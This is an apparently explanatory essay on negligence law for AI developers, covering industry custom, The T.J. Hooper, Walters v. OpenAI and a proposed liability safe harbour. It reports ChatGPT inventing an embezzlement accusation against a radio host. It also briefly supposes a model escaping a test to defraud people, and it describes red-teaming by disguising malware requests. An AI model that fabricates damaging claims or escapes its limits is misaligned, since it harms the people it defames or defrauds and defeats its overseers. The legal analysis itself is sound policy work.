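Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ramakrishnan are the reporters for the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, according to The ALI Adviser. In October 2025, a year after the project's approval, the Institute's project page contained the project's aim and a list of participants, but no guidance on what reasonable care requires of an AI developer. Only members and participants could open the project documents.

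Ramakrishnan's role could lead to the malfunction doctrine being included in the principles. But a draft becomes the Institute's official position only after both the Council and the members approve it.

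## What industry safety practices prove

When experts disagree about the value of a precaution, a jury can look at what other companies do. *Navigating AI liability*, the apparent summary of the report by Smith and colleagues, lists industry standards and safety practices as possible evidence of reasonable care. The primer's key findings in *AI Liability* are more definite, saying that if most or many companies take a precaution, courts will typically regard that as strong evidence that omitting it is negligent.

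Lawyers call a precaution that is common in an industry an industry custom. A plaintiff can use custom to rebut a developer's claim that the precaution was unaffordable or that nobody knew about the risk. If four out of five competitors test their models for hacking skills before release, the fifth can hardly make either claim. Custom is weaker evidence of how much harm the tests prevent, since companies may copy one another or adopt a practice for publicity.

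A developer that skips a common precaution can still defend itself by showing that it did something comparably rigorous. Suppose most developers filter out requests for malware, but one removes hacking material from its training data instead. That developer would need test results showing that its model was about as hard to misuse as models with the filter.

### The precautions in the primer

Several of the practices the primer recommends take place before release. Developers evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities by giving it tasks such as breaking into a practice network, which shows how much damage a malicious user could do with it. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave, for example by disguising a request for malware as a homework exercise. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, can then teach the model to refuse such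 requests.

Other precautions apply while people use the model. Many customers reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. The developer can scan this traffic for signs of danger, block a reply or close an account. It can also add a separate filter to catch dangerous answers when the model fails to refuse.

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey also recommend strong security for a model's weights, the numbers set in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. People who download a published model can do the same. The primer therefore suggests releasing potentially dangerous systems in ways that make others less likely to remove the safeguards.

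Developers that publish their weights cannot monitor models running on other people's computers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that these developers would in effect face strict liability, because a company that keeps its weights private can always take stronger precautions. A court could avoid that result by comparing open developers with one another, but it could also ask whether publishing a dangerous model was reasonable at all.

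The jury has to judge a developer by what was reasonable when it acted, so a test that became common in 2026 proves little about a model released in 2024. Courts also generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant improved its precautions after the accident, because companies might then hesitate to fix a dangerous product.

### The T.J. Hooper

Following industry custom helps a developer, but it is not a complete defence. The classic authority is Learned Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs on the route had heard radio forecasts of the storm and taken shelter. The two tugs that sailed on had no working radios.

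The tugs' owner could point out that supplying radios was not customary. Hand found that only one company did so, while the others left crews to bring their own. The court still held the owner liable. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. The court technically held that the tugs were unseaworthy under maritime law, but lawyers cite the case for negligence generally.

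AI developers can therefore be negligent even if the whole industry is careless. If no developer checked whether its hacking tests could reach the internet, a jury could still find the omission unreasonable, because the check is easy and the danger is obvious. The argument is harder to make for a precaution that nobody has tried. The barge owners could point to a device already on sale and to tugs that had used it to avoid the storm, but a plaintiff who says that a developer should have used a new training method may have only a research paper as evidence.

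Industry custom may be an especially poor guide to reasonable care when the people at risk are not the company's customers. Customers who dislike a company's precautions can sometimes switch to a competitor, which gives the company a reason to improve. A hospital that loses its computers to an AI-written worm may never have dealt with the developer, so the industry's usual precautions may not protect it enough.

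Defendants that follow custom still have a considerable advantage. Weil argues in Noema that courts are unlikely to find a developer negligent if it took the standard precautions. A plaintiff who relies on *The T.J. Hooper* has to persuade a jury that the whole industry was wrong, and will usually need an expert willing to testify that it was.

### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia court considered industry practice in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not access the internet. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT then invented a summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money. According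 to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl knew within an hour and a half that this was false.

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025, which ended the case without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds for the decision. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not established fault, and he had not shown any damage and had admitted suffering none.

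Cason judged fault by asking what a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience normal in its profession would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce false output, and Walters did not rebut this. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters produced no deposition testimony, documents or expert report showing negligence. Cason also noted OpenAI's extensive warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong.

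Walters argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, because a developer operating a language model would be liable for its mistakes "no matter the care it took" (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog). This answer is consistent with Weil's point that a plaintiff must name a precaution other than not building the system.

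Walters could have made a narrower argument from the facts. ChatGPT correctly told Riehl that it could not read the link, but then summarised the document anyway. An expert might have testified that a reasonable developer would have trained the model to keep refusing, or that competing chatbots already refused consistently. That testimony would have given the court a specific precaution to consider, although Walters would still have lost on the other two grounds.

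Because Walters offered no such evidence, the case did not test whether an industry leader can be negligent for failing to adopt a better method. Cason also applied a defamation standard that compares a publisher with others in its profession, so custom mattered more than it would in an ordinary injury case. That standard resembles the rule for doctors and lawyers that Choi suggests for AI developers. The decision is a trial court ruling, so it does not bind other courts.

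AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) supports the decision because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors. That is plausible for a company behind its competitors, but a leading company that already meets the standard has less to gain in court from improving further. Warnings to users also do little for non-users whom a model injures.

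Goldman observes that OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets its own industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may struggle to do so. Goldman also expects expensive disputes over which companies belong to the industry, what their standards are, and whether a defendant should have adopted a newer, more effective method.

### Written standards

Lawyers will also look for written standards. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, courts are likely to determine what counts as reasonable care from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and later assessments of what precautions were possible. Defendants may reply that no settled standard existed at the time and that they followed prevailing practice. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following prevailing practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still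 find the defendant negligent.

The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, but an expert witness can use it to explain how a careful company identifies, measures and manages risks. If the developer in the pharmacy example never assessed the risk of wrong doses, the framework would help the customer argue that the developer should have. A developer that had assessed the risk thoroughly could cite the framework in its defence. But following the framework mainly shows that the company had a sensible process, since the framework sets no maximum error rate for drug doses.

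A company's internal policy can also become evidence against it if its staff ignored the policy. Courts usually let the jury consider such a policy without treating it as the legal standard. If every broken internal rule automatically proved negligence, companies would have a reason to promise as little as possible.

Van der Merwe and colleagues say that failing to meet industry standards is strong evidence of negligence, but violating a safety statute carries more weight. Complying with a statute is usually not a complete defence, because the statute may set only a minimum. For example, a driver who stays under the speed limit can still be going too fast in fog.

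Companies can also voluntarily agree to common safety standards. Breaking such a commitment would not violate a safety statute, but a plaintiff could cite the standards as evidence of custom, perhaps even against a developer that never agreed to them. If that developer is small, it could argue that controls designed for large companies are unreasonable for it. If the plaintiff could obtain an outside auditor's report, it could show what a company knew about a weakness before an accident.

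### Clearer standards or protection from lawsuits

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey suggest that safety-minded developers can influence what courts expect of their competitors. They recommend developing new safety procedures, using and publicising them, and having industry bodies issue them as formal standards. Courts could then consider those standards when judging a company that had no part in writing them.

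Fear of lawsuits could reduce this openness. According to The ALI Adviser, Ramakrishnan predicts in a later article that the threat of tort liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing many new and poorly understood risks, and concludes that no change in tort doctrine will adequately solve this problem. A company that publishes a new test also gives plaintiffs a way to show what its older models lacked.

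The primer also suggests that legislators clarify who is liable for AI harms, and perhaps set minimum safety requirements for especially dangerous kinds of development. Regulation could help where the threat of damages fails to deter developers. Some may dismiss a serious risk because they hold unusual views, and others may have too few assets to pay for the harm they could cause.

Other RAND work has considered a wider range of policies. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a panel discussion whose participants proposed six tools, including courts and safe harbours, which protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, start from uncertainty about how well legal and policy measures would reduce catastrophic risks.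 They put the question to 24 U.S. experts in a Delphi study, which collects expert judgements over several rounds. Such a study can identify the measures that experts consider promising but cannot measure how many accidents liability has prevented.

Ball proposes a safe harbour for frontier developers. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards, and developers could volunteer for certification and yearly audits. Certification would protect developers from all tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew it because they broke the standards. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax bodies. Victims could still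 sue over a developer's own use of a model, for instance if the model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

Ball argues that judges and juries without technical expertise would otherwise write the first substantive rules for AI, in whatever order accidents and lawsuits arose. Ball also compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators are not liable when criminals use it for fraud. AI can be misused in even more ways, and Ball doubts that foreseeability could limit liability for a technology as general as intelligence. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Ball estimates that victims receive roughly 50% of the money, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

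The main objection to the safe harbour is that victims would bear the losses caused by developers' carelessness. A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, argues that high litigation costs do not justify erasing liability for negligent developers, and points to proposals for making lawsuits cheaper. Under the full safe harbour, a hospital attacked with an AI-written worm could not recover damages from a certified developer whose negligence was not gross, and its only claim might be against a hacker nobody can find. The safe harbour would also limit the principle in *The T.J. Hooper*, because a court could not hold a certified developer liable for ordinary negligence even if the private body's standards had fallen behind.

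Ball suggests some weaker versions. The full protection could apply only to smaller accidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. Or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let the plaintiff prove otherwise. The hospital could then still argue that the whole industry had overlooked a cheap safeguard. Ball acknowledges that some developers might not join in return for this weaker protection. Plaintiffs already have to prove breach, so the presumption would add little unless the law also required stronger evidence to overcome it.
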